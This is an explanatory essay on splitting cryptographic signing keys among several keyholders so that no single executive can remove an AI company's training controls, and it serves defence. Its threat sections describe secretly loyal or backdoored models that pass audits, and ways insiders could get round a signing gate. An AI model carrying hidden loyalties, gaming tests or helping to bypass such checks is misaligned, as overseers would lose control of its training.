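# Splitting cryptographic keys so that no single executive can disable AI training controls

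## Training controls and the executives who could remove them

Split-key authorisation prevents any one person from making a computer system do something important alone. Several people each hold a secret cryptographic key, or a piece of one, and the system acts only when enough of them have signed the instruction. The operators of the internet's naming system and many firms that store cryptocurrency use such an arrangement. An AI company could apply it to the large cluster of linked chips on which it trains its models. The cluster would then reject any training job, saved model or rule change that lacked signatures from several people, such as directors, safety staff and an outside auditor.

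The signatures would protect the company's training controls, which are the rules, checks and monitors that limit how it may train a model. In an ordinary company, such controls last as long as senior management wants them to. Splitting the key is meant to change that, and the main question is whether it would stop a chief executive who wants to remove a control.

### How a company trains a model

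A large AI model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them. Training adjusts the weights.

1. Code. Engineers, and increasingly AI agents working for them, write the program that carries out the training.
2. Data. Staff gather and filter the material. Pre-training, the long first phase, uses enormous collections of text, much of it public. Post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, uses smaller and mostly private sets.
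3. Reward or grading rules. In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. Job launch. Someone submits a job, a file that names the code, the data, the settings and the number of chips, and a scheduling program assigns it to machines on the cluster.
5. Checkpoints. At intervals the job saves a copy of the weights, so that staff can test the model or resume after a failure.
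6. Release. The company chooses a checkpoint, tests it and puts it to use, usually among its own staff first and then with customers.

A company can place controls at any of these steps. At job launch, it can require that a second person review all code and data entering the run. During the run, it can require evidence that continuing is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but described full "safety cases" like those used in aviation as an aspiration. At the checkpoint stage, the company can check that the file about to be used is the one that training produced. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the attack this check is meant to stop, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real model's weights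 with the poisoned ones. They think the most promising defence is to sign checkpoints and verify their origin at each stage.

Testing the finished model is not a sufficient substitute for controls on the training pipeline, because some kinds of tampering are very hard to detect from outside. One example is a secret loyalty, where someone deliberately trains a model to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests and hides the fact. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models with narrow loyalties of this kind. Auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to identify them, but monitoring the training data did reveal the poisoned examples. Data monitoring also has limits: Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack on post-training data in which an AI judge could not filter out the bad samples even when told exactly how the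 attack worked. If neither testing the model nor monitoring the data reliably detects tampering, it matters a good deal who could put data into the run.

### Why senior insiders are a separate problem

Most security against insiders is designed to stop someone like an intern. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats a Chinese news report that an intern sabotaged model training by manipulating code. A company can give an intern few permissions, log what he does, have a senior colleague review his changes and dismiss him if he misbehaves, but all of these measures depend on someone having authority over him.

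No one in the daily chain of command outranks a chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, and that they can present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They can also fire the reviewers. Karl Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers, argued in October 2026 that OpenAI's latest firings showed the danger of letting AI companies police themselves (Koch 2026, in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Whatever the merits of those dismissals, a leader who can fire a reviewer can avoid the review without any technical skill.

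Executives often have the authority to remove a training control as part of their job, so they would not need to bypass it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists approving a costly pre-training run and weakening the oversight of AI agents among the decisions that people still make at the leading companies. Those people are chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for scaling policy, and members of safety and security committees.

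So far, leaders have been restrained mostly by their need for other people to do the work. A chief executive who wants a monitor removed from a training run has to ask an engineer, who may refuse, resign or tell others. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, said in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that someone grabbing power today depends on many helpers with scruples, and that sufficiently capable AI could replace them. This replacement is well under way at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents write over 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that people review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do.

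Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate power grab needs, and to refuse to take part even when the request comes from Anthropic. It lists a takeover by Anthropic or its employees among the most catastrophic outcomes. It also mentions internal mechanisms meant to prevent the company's official channels from training Claude in harmful ways, but does not describe them. A model's willingness to refuse is useful, but it comes from training and more training can remove it, whereas a check on the training job itself does not depend on the model's character.

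There is little evidence on how likely an executive is to abuse this position. Banerjee and Aarne rate attacks by insiders as moderately likely, though less likely than attacks by states. Their precedents for executives are Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron, none of which involved an AI company. Developers seem to accept that they are exposed to insiders in general. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

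The most common threat to a training control is probably an executive acting in good faith, with a deadline to meet and a decent argument for removing the control. One such argument is that human review is slow. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and they expect this waiting to become a bigger drawback as everything around it speeds up.

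### Forethought's case for security against the top

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the worst case. Once AI systems can do AI research, a chief executive no longer needs human researchers to change a model. She can order her AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to her. Each generation then passes the loyalty on to the one it builds, until loyal systems are at work in government and the armed forces. Testing models at the point of sale may come too late, since they would already be working to pass the tests. The tampering therefore has to be stopped inside the company, at the first compromised training run, and the paper concludes that security must be "robust to even the most senior insiders".

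They were writing in April 2025 about AI much stronger than any that existed, and they conceded that it would then have been very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed. The first step has since come closer. Pistillo and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's estimate, the share of its AI research and development led by its models rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

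Forethought proposes several measures that bear on training:

- Separation of duties. Different teams control different stages of development, and they should remain different human teams even after AI can do all the work. A leader then has to win over several groups.
- Several reviewers for all code used in developing a model.
- A digital fingerprint of the weights, taken immediately after training and kept in several safe places. Staff compare the model with the fingerprint at intervals, and a person who alters the weights would have to alter every copy of the record too.
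- More sign-offs for bigger jobs. Projects that use a lot of computing power carry more risk, so they could need approval from more people and a deeper review.

The fingerprint is the easiest of these controls to overrate, because it only catches changes made after training ends. If someone deliberately trains the model badly, the resulting weights will still have a valid fingerprint, so the run must also be approved before it starts. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, by another group of researchers, recommends much the same thing in more general terms, asking developers for "zero-trust governance for pipeline access, including for executives". Zero trust means that the system checks every request anew, whoever makes it.

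The authors acknowledge that a leader bent on seizing power could remove many of these measures, but they still expect the measures to help by making removal harder. Other powerful people would lose by the removal of some safeguards and might resist it. Safeguards that hardly slow anyone down are also difficult to argue against. And many leaders may be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but would not dismantle a security system to get it.

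This seems right but incomplete, because how hard the rule is to remove depends heavily on how the company enforces it. If "two reviewers must approve" is a line in a policy document, an executive can remove it with one email. Requiring cryptographic signatures can make it harder to remove.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and the gate

Suppose a company requires every large training job to run with a monitor that halts the job if the model tampers with its own grading. The monitor keeps raising false alarms, and the job is three weeks late. The chief executive tells an engineer to launch the job without the monitor.

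In this company, a job file lists the code, data, grading rules and monitor, and identifies each by its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed public formula computes from a file of any size. A common formula, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Finding a second file that matches a given hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Someone who prepares both files, a harmless one to show people and a harmful one to run, would need only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but that is still far more than any computer could make. Because the job file contains the hashes of all its parts, its own hash identifies the whole job.

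Five people are keyholders: the chief executive, the head of safety, the head of security, an independent director and an outside auditor. Each has a key pair, which consists of a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. Software computes the public key from the private one, and no practical method is known for going the other way. To approve a job, a keyholder feeds the private key and the job's hash into a signing formula, and the result is a digital signature. In symbols, with *sk* for the private key, *pk* for the public key and *h* for the hash:

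σ = Sign(*sk*, *h*)

Verify(*pk*, *h*, σ) = true or false

Anyone with the public key can run the second formula. It returns true only if the signature σ came from the matching private key and was made for that very hash, so nobody can lift a signature from one job and attach it to another. (Engineers can also split a single private key into pieces among several people, and keep keys in tamper-resistant hardware.)

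The gate is the software or hardware that stands between the job file and the chips. It stores the five public keys and a signing rule, in this case a 3-of-5 rule, which means any three of the five keyholders must sign. Any group of keyholders large enough to satisfy the rule is a quorum. When a job arrives, the gate computes its hash, runs the verification formula on each signature, and starts the job if at least three different keyholders have signed. It also has to confirm that the code and data the machines load match the hashes in the file. Otherwise someone could get approval for one program and run another.

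The engineer does as the chief executive asked and deletes the line for the monitor from the approved job file, which carries three valid signatures. The deletion changes the file's hash, so all three signatures fail. He signs the new file himself, but although his signature is genuine, his key is not on the list. The chief executive then adds her signature. The job does not start, because the gate counts only one valid signature and the rule requires three.

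The engineer could also try resubmitting an old job that the keyholders approved before the monitor existed, since its signatures are still mathematically valid. To prevent this, each job file needs a serial number or an expiry date, and the gate has to check it.

The gate compares numbers, and no step in this procedure involves judgement about monitors. A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular private key on a particular hash, but it is no evidence that the keyholder read the job, understood it or signed freely.

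### Three questions to ask of any such scheme

The chief executive in the example still has moves left, and they suggest three questions to put to every real arrangement of this kind.

Only the keyholders are supposed to be able to produce a valid signature, but anyone who can get a key used can obtain one. That could be a thief, a court, an IT department that administers the laptops that hold the keys, or a colleague with a misleading story. For example, the chief executive might describe a new training job as a bug fix for false alarms, and two busy keyholders might sign it.

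Whoever maintains the gate probably reports to the chief executive. If the head of infrastructure can edit the list of public keys or switch off the check, the number of keyholders makes no difference. Changes to the gate therefore need a quorum too, as does any emergency route past it, often called break-glass access. The gate also controls only the machines behind it, and a company can rent others. Using any of these means to reach the forbidden result without a quorum is a bypass.

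People resign, fall ill and lose keys, so every scheme needs a procedure for naming new keyholders. In the example, the chief executive holds one key herself, and the heads of safety and security work for her. If she can dismiss them and their keys pass to the successors she appoints, she can get the three required signatures without deceiving anyone or tampering with the gate. The company could prevent this by requiring the director or the auditor to be among the three signers, but that safeguard would depend on who appoints the director and who pays the auditor.

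## How a signing key is split among several holders

When the gate rejected the chief executive's job, each of the five keyholders had a complete key. Engineers can instead create one key and split it into shares, so that no keyholder has a usable key alone. The choice affects whether anyone can tell who approved a job, how the company replaces a keyholder, and where an insider would attack.

### Shamir's secret sharing

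Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* introduced the standard method for splitting a key. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a curve of degree *k* − 1. A dealer, meaning the person or machine that splits the key, draws a random curve of that degree that crosses the vertical axis at the key's numerical value. The dealer then gives each keyholder one other point on the curve.

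A private key is just a very large number, so a small number can stand in for it. Suppose the secret is 7, and any three of five keyholders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 23 becomes 6. The dealer picks two random numbers, 4 and 2, and forms the curve

f(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x²

| Keyholder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
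|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 13 | 23 | 37 | 55 | 77 |
| Share (f(x) modulo 17) | 13 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

To recover the secret, three keyholders multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weights, named after the mathematician Lagrange, depend only on which keyholders are present. Keyholder *i*'s weight λᵢ is the product of j / (j − i) over the other keyholders *j* in the group. For keyholders 1, 2 and 3:

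λ₁ = (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1)(3 − 1)) = 3

λ₂ = (1 × 3) / ((1 − 2)(3 − 2)) = −3

λ₃ = (1 × 2) / ((1 − 3)(2 − 3)) = 1

3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 1 × 3 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17

Another group uses other weights and gets the same answer. Keyholders 2, 4 and 5 have the weights 9, 12 and 14, and 9 × 6 + 12 × 4 + 14 × 9 = 228, which also leaves a remainder of 7. (Dividing by 3 modulo 17 means multiplying by 6, because 3 × 6 = 18 leaves 1.)

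If only keyholders 1 and 2 collude, they lack the third share, y. Their sum is 39 − 18 + y, or 4 + y modulo 17. Since the dealer chose the curve at random, y is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, and so is the secret. Two shares therefore rule out no possible secret, no matter how fast the colluders' computer is. The same argument holds for real keys, where the modulus is typically a prime of about 77 digits.

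### The danger of putting the key back together

The simplest way to sign with a shared key is to bring three shares to one computer, which reconstructs the key and signs. While the computer holds the whole key, anyone who controls the computer can copy the key and later sign anything without the keyholders. At an AI company, that computer would probably belong to the IT department, which reports to the chief executive. The dealer who split the key is just as dangerous, because the dealer had the whole key beforehand.

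Multisignature, the method in the earlier example, avoids the problem by never using a single key. Each keyholder generates a key pair on a separate device, and only the public key leaves that device.

A threshold signature still uses a single key but never assembles it. The keyholders' devices exchange messages to produce one ordinary signature, which the gate checks against one public key. The first mathematical step is to create the key without anyone seeing it.

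### Distributed key generation

The method uses elliptic curves with a fixed public point *B*. Anyone can multiply *B* by a number, but no publicly known method can practically recover the number from the result. Multiplying *B* by a secret number therefore gives a public commitment to the secret, a value that others can check against later without learning the secret.

1. Each keyholder invents a random curve of the right degree, as if they were the dealer.
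2. Each publishes a commitment to every coefficient of that curve.
3. Each privately sends every other keyholder one point on the curve.
4. The recipients check their points against the commitments and complain publicly if one fails.
5. Each keyholder adds up the points received, including one from their own curve. The total is that keyholder's share.

The private key is the sum of the five constant terms, and nobody computes it. If the five keyholders had picked 3, 11, 9, 15 and 3 as their constants, the sum would be 41, so the private key would be 7 (41 modulo 17). Each keyholder publishes a commitment to their constant, and the sum of these commitments is the public key. Each keyholder should prove that they know their own constant. Otherwise the last one to publish could choose a commitment that cancels out the others, and so control the key alone.

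Buyers of a threshold signing product should ask how it generates the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, is the reference specification for FROST, a leading threshold scheme. It leaves key generation out of scope and describes only the version with a trusted dealer, in an appendix. A product can therefore follow the specification exactly and still expose the whole key to one machine when the key is generated.

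### Signing with shares

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are easy to split. With one signer, who has the private key *s* and the public key *PK* = *s*·*B*, signing works as follows:

1. The signer picks a fresh random number *r*, called a nonce, and computes *R* = *r*·*B*.
2. A hash of *R*, the public key and the message gives a number *c*, the challenge.
3. The signer computes *z* = *r* + *c*·*s*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*).

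The gate accepts if *z*·*B* = *R* + *c*·*PK*. The random *r* hides the key *s* inside *z*. If a signer used the same *r* for two messages, anyone could subtract one *z* from the other and solve for *s*.

The formula for *z* is linear because it only adds secrets together and multiplies them by a public number. Each keyholder can therefore compute a part, zᵢ = rᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share and λᵢ the Lagrange weight, and the parts add up to *z*. In the small example, suppose the challenge is 5 and the nonces of keyholders 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 9 and 4. Their parts are 10, 4 and 2, which add up to 16. Someone with the whole key would get the same result, since 15 + 5 × 7 = 50, which is 16 modulo 17, but the keyholders got it without revealing their shares or reconstructing the key, 7.

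In this simple version, one signer can forge the others' approval of a job they have never seen. If the chief executive is one of the three signers, she can open a few hundred approvals of harmless jobs at the same time and wait for the other two signers to publish their values of *R* in all of them. She then chooses her own values so that the challenges in the harmless sessions add up to the challenge for the hidden job. When the others answer the harmless requests, she adds up their answers, and the total completes a valid signature on the hidden job.

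FROST blocks this by giving each signer two nonces and tying them to the message. A coordinator, usually a server, passes the messages around.

In round one, each signer generates two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = dᵢ·B and Eᵢ = eᵢ·B.

In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer hashes the public key, the message, the list and their own number to get a binding factor ρᵢ. The group's *R* is the sum of all the Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ, and the challenge *c* follows from it as before. Each signer returns

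zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ

and deletes the nonces. The coordinator adds up the answers.

If the chief executive now changes her commitment or the message in any session, the binding factors change too, and so do the nonces the other holders effectively use in that session. Each change also alters the target value, so she can no longer make the sums match.

The coordinator cannot forge a signature, but it chooses the message and who takes part. A chief executive whose staff run the coordinator could send every request to the three keyholders most likely to approve. Connolly and colleagues also point out that FROST is not robust, since any participant can spoil a signature by sending a bad answer or none at all. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad answer, but FROST cannot identify a silent signer, so the surrounding software must. Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding misbehaving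 participants from future runs. This is reasonable for servers, but at an AI company the silent participant may be the head of safety declining to approve the job.

### Who signed, and who can find out

A multisignature identifies the keyholders who approved a job, but a FROST signature looks the same whichever three made it. The coordinating server logs who took part, but the log is not part of the signature, and whoever runs the server could edit it. After a harmful training run, all five keyholders could therefore deny having signed.

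Hiding which holders signed also gives some protection to those who refuse. If a list names three signers out of five, a chief executive can see who did not sign and punish them. The protection may be small in a group of five who all know each other.

In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo tried to keep signers traceable while hiding their identities from the public. In their general construction, the signers first make an accountable threshold signature, which identifies who signed. The party that combines their partial signatures encrypts the result to a tracing key and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted signature is valid. The public can then check the approval without learning who signed. Whoever holds the tracing key can decrypt the signature and identify the signers. A company could give that key to an outside auditor,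 so that an investigator could learn who signed but the chief executive could not. The gate would need special software, because an ordinary signature checker cannot read the encrypted signature and its proof.

The methods also differ when keyholders leave. With multisignature, someone must replace the old public key at the gate with a new one, which is a visible change. With a threshold key, the keyholders can make the replacement among themselves. Each of three current keyholders multiplies their share by its Lagrange weight and splits the result among the new group with a fresh random curve. Each new keyholder adds up the pieces received to get a new share. The public key stays the same, so nobody can tell from the gate that the keyholders have changed. The former keyholders' shares still work unless enough of them delete their copies, which nobody can verify.

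Multisignature seems the better default for a gate that the company builds itself and that checks a few approvals a day. It records who signed, makes changes of keyholder visible and needs no unusual cryptography. Threshold signatures make more sense where the checking device accepts only one signature, checked against one public key, and the company cannot change the device, as with some firmware. They are also useful where outsiders should not learn who the keyholders are.

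### Refreshing shares

A thief might steal shares one at a time over many months. In 1995, Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki and colleagues described a defence called proactive secret sharing, in which the keyholders regularly replace all the shares without changing the key.

Each keyholder contributes a random curve that equals zero at x = 0, the position of the secret, and all keyholders add the curves' values at their own positions to their shares. Suppose the curves add up to g(x) = 2x + x². The five old shares, 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9, become 16, 14, 1, 11 and 10 modulo 17. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 still recover the secret: 3 × 16 − 3 × 14 + 1 = 7. A thief who combines keyholder 1's old share with the new shares of 2 and 3 gets 3 × 13 − 3 × 14 + 1 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17 instead of 7.

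The thief therefore has to collect three shares between one refresh and the next. Refreshing does not stop a thief who already has three shares from the same period, since those give the whole key. It also relies on keyholders deleting their old shares, because any three who keep theirs can go on using them. It does not stop a keyholder from copying or selling a share.

### Rules richer than k-of-n

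Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, any three keyholders can sign. Requiring one of the three to be the independent director or the outside auditor takes a more complex access structure, which is the full list of keyholder combinations that count as a quorum.

With multisignature, this takes a line of code at the gate, since each signature the gate receives identifies its signer. That line needs the same protection as the rest of the gate's code.

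With a threshold key, the rule has to be built into the shares. One method, called replicated sharing, makes the key the sum of several random pieces and gives copies of each piece to several people. The designer first lists the largest groups that should not be able to sign. There are eight in this example: the three insiders together (the chief executive and the heads of safety and security), and the seven pairs that include at least one outsider. The designer then makes one piece for each group and gives it to everyone outside that group. The three insiders together hold seven of the eight pieces, and only the director and the auditor have the eighth. Any group the rule permits has all eight between them. Because the key is the sum of the pieces, the keyholders can still produce Schnorr signatures without assembling it.

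The number of pieces grows quickly with the size of the group. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) shows that a plain k-of-n rule needs as many pieces as there are ways to choose k − 1 people out of n. That is 10 pieces for 3-of-5 and more than 565 million for 16-of-32. The number is manageable for a group the size of a board.

### Quorums inside a hardware security module

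Many organisations keep signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs without releasing them. Entrust's nShield modules, for example, enforce quorums with two sets of smartcards, each with its own k-of-n rule. Operator cards unlock particular signing keys, and administrator cards control the system that protects all the keys.

The signing key is stored encrypted on an ordinary disk, and the operator cards hold shares of the secret that unlocks it. Keyholders insert their cards one after another and type their passphrases. The module combines the shares inside its casing, decrypts the key and signs. The secret is still reassembled in one place, but the module is built so that nobody can copy the key out.

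The cards unlock the key without approving any particular job. Once a quorum has loaded the key, software on the attached computer can usually request signatures until someone removes the last card or a time limit runs out. The owner can also create cards that leave the key loaded after they are removed. Three directors who unlock the key for one training job may therefore be authorising everything the computer sends in the next hour. If each job needs its own approval, the company must enforce that elsewhere, for example with separate signatures at the gate.

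The administrator cards matter even more because, with the usual recovery option for lost cards switched on, an administrator quorum can issue a new set of operator cards and transfer the existing signing keys to it. An administrator quorum can also add another module to the system, replace the administrators' own cards and, if the owner allowed it at setup, reset forgotten passphrases. Suppose a company gives operator cards to five directors and outsiders under a 3-of-5 rule, and administrator cards to three IT staff under a 2-of-3 rule. Two IT staff who answer to the chief executive can then issue themselves new operator cards, so the company effectively has a 2-of-3 rule.

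The owner can switch recovery off when setting up the system, but then losing three of the five operator cards makes the key permanently unusable. The alternative is to give the administrator cards to people at least as independent as the operators, which depends on how a company chooses its keyholders and thresholds.

### Keys that must last for years

Splitting a key only protects it against people who would steal or misuse the shares. Someone who can calculate the private key from the public one needs no shares, and any infrastructure engineer can read the public key in the gate. A large quantum computer could do this calculation for FROST, because FROST depends on elliptic curves. The main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard from the US standards agency NIST that relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

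ML-DSA is harder to split than Schnorr. Its central formula, *z* = *y* + *c*·s₁, looks almost the same, with *y* as the nonce and s₁ as part of the private key. But the numbers in *z* have to stay small, and a second quantity, which depends on another part of the key, must also stay within a permitted range. If either check fails, the signer must discard the attempt and start again. Without this step, each signature would leak a little of the key. A single signer can run both checks privately, but a group has to run the second without anyone having the part of the key it depends on. Lagrange weights cause further trouble because they can be very large. De Sclavis and colleagues describe an attack on careless designs in which someone collects one keyholder's answers from many different signing groups and solves for that keyholder's share.

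Several designs get round this, but with drawbacks. Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, count 16 to 29 rounds of messages per signature for a scheme called Quorus, and 14 per attempt for Trilithium, which supports only two keyholders. Another design needs three rounds per attempt but supports at most six keyholders. Their own scheme, TALUS, needs one round if the keyholders trust a secure chip to do the checks, or two if they don't. The two-round version assumes that most keyholders are honest. It also needs at least 2k − 1 keyholders in total, where k is the number required to sign, so it can run a 3-of-5 rule but not a 4-of-5.

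*MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2026) distinguishes between the participation threshold, which is how many holders must agree to sign, and the corruption threshold, which is how many can be malicious without making the system insecure. In FROST, the corruption threshold is always one less than the participation threshold. Other schemes may add their own conditions, so a buyer should ask about both thresholds.

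Kao and Chang also proved that for any scheme that produces standard ML-DSA signatures and reveals a nonce that is the sum of the keyholders' contributions, an attacker can recover the key after about a billion (2³⁰) signatures. For TALUS, they require a new key after about 16,384 (2¹⁴) signatures. A gate that handles 100 approvals a day would reach that limit in under six months, while one that handles only ten large jobs a week would take more than thirty years. Replacing the key also changes the public key, so the gate must be updated each time.

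People respond more slowly than servers, and a protocol with many rounds needs all their devices online at the same time. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, includes a version for human approvers. They prepare their nonces in advance, and each responds once within a window of, say, five minutes. Two servers do the secret checking, and at least one must be honest. However, a trusted dealer hands out the shares, and because the nonces are again sums, the billion-signature limit appears to apply here too.

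NIST has not standardised any of these. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), published in January, invites public submissions of threshold schemes, each with a specification, working code and test results. Signing schemes for NIST's own algorithms must produce signatures that existing checkers accept. Brandão describes the exercise as a way to gather reference material, not a competition to select a standard, and in January he expected a report in about 2027. Teams must first present a preview, and NIST lists 60 previews, 24 of them from the autumn round in September and October. Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, all for threshold ML-DSA, appeared in earlier rounds. The autumn list has no further scheme labelled as threshold ML-DSA signing, but it includes one for distributed generation of elliptic-curve and lattice keys. NIST had planned to receive complete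 packages by 19 October but now says it will confirm the deadlines after the autumn talks.

Two announcements then made the choice of algorithm more pressing. On 30 November, Anthropic published its AI's findings about lattices, including a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, judged the attack far from practical. According to the panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-DSA. But the panel expects the attack to improve. It advises using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace.

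On 2 December, US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of the most sensitive government systems to find and remove several widely used methods, though it did not say that anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA's list covers EdDSA signatures, pairing-based cryptography and, for two other common uses, every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521 (quoted in Garrett, *What do we do with keys?*, 2026). None of the five versions in FROST's specification uses either of those two curves.

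Experts disagree about what this means. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Four of FROST's five versions use curves of about that size. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Garrett likewise notes that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, and that leaving one out does not mean it is insecure. The public evidence does not settle the question, but a company creating a key today does not need the answer. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at all approved sizes after 2030 anyway. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remains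 confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

AI companies have a particular reason to hurry because their own models are finding these weaknesses, so a chief executive might learn that a gate's algorithm is weak before the keyholders do.

The easiest precaution is to use multisignature with ML-DSA. Each keyholder has an ordinary ML-DSA key, and the gate counts the signatures, so the company does not have to wait for threshold ML-DSA to mature. A signature at the middle security level is about 3.3 kilobytes, and a gate guarding a training cluster can easily handle three of them. For extra safety, each keyholder could also sign with a scheme based on different mathematics, and the gate could require both signatures.

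The gate will also need a way to change signature algorithms, which an attacker could use to bypass it. If someone breaks the old algorithm while the gate still accepts changes signed with it, they can forge approval for a switch to their own keys. The company should therefore install replacement keys while the old ones are still secure, and it must then remove the old ones. Hurst makes the same point about the certificates behind secure websites, where a computer that trusts the new root key stays exposed for as long as it also trusts the old one.

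## Signed training jobs and signed checkpoints

Google already uses a system that blocks unapproved software, although it built the system to protect users' data, not to restrain executives. The system is called Binary Authorization for Borg, and Borg is the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google (2019) first described the system publicly in December 2019, and Lees and Chuvakin (2025) confirm that the company still uses it to verify where its code came from.

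### How Google checks a job before it runs

The fullest account is Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024. A piece of software goes through these steps:

1. Review. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer has to approve it before it enters the shared code repository. The owners of the affected system must agree to it.
2. Build. A locked-down build system, separate from the engineers who order the build, turns the source code into a runnable program. It also signs a certificate that lists the source code, the other components, the build settings and the program's hash, so that staff can trace the program back to its source.
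3. Policy. Each service has a policy that fixes what code and settings may run under the service's name. By default, both must have come through the reviewed repository. Changing the policy is itself a code change that needs review.
4. Launch. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. If the job passes, the controller gives it a cryptographic certificate, which it needs in order to identify itself to other services and get data from them. If it fails, it does not start, even if the person who submitted it normally has permission to launch jobs.
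5. Rechecking. At least once a day, another process compares running jobs with the current policies and notifies a service's owners of any job that no longer complies.

The system also has a break-glass route for outages, when engineers may need to run unreviewed code. A developer can set an emergency flag, type a justification and launch the job anyway. The system logs the job with a snapshot of its code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar route in a version that Google sells to customers. The customer adds a "breakglass" label to the job, and the label then appears in the audit logs.

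A record like this deters an engineer, because someone senior will read it. It would not deter a chief executive who ordered the launch, since both teams that get the notice work for her. A training gate also has less need of such a route. When an email service fails, users suffer every minute, but when a training run starts a day late, the company loses only time and money. A company could let any one keyholder stop a run and still require a quorum to start one.

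The best case for an emergency route is when a model is already doing damage and the developer has just trained a repaired version. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. In an emergency like this, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, but the developer could not do so alone.

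Google's gate is limited as a model for training because it is designed to stop an employee acting alone. An author and one cooperative reviewer can get most code through, and a chief executive can usually find two cooperative engineers. The gate also makes exceptions for much of the work that a training gate would have to cover. Development jobs that do not touch sensitive data can run with fewer controls, and services can opt out of the launch check with an adequate justification. Google also says that the iterative development of machine-learning code does not suit human review before launch, and says only that it uses alternative controls there.

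### Signing a finished model

Separate tools sign the model weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, announced a model signing specification in June 2025, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and others. The software hashes every file in the model and writes a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the manifest as a list of each file's path and hash. The signer signs this manifest, so changing even one weight invalidates the signature.

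The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore is an open-source signing service that ties a signature to a login, such as a work email account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a recipient checking a model by entering the identity they expect and the login provider that vouches for it. Sigstore spares people from looking after long-lived keys, but it gives power to whoever runs the logins. If the company runs them, an administrator who can reset the head of safety's account can sign as her. Sigstore records signatures in a public log, so the head of safety could discover the forgery afterwards if she checked the log.

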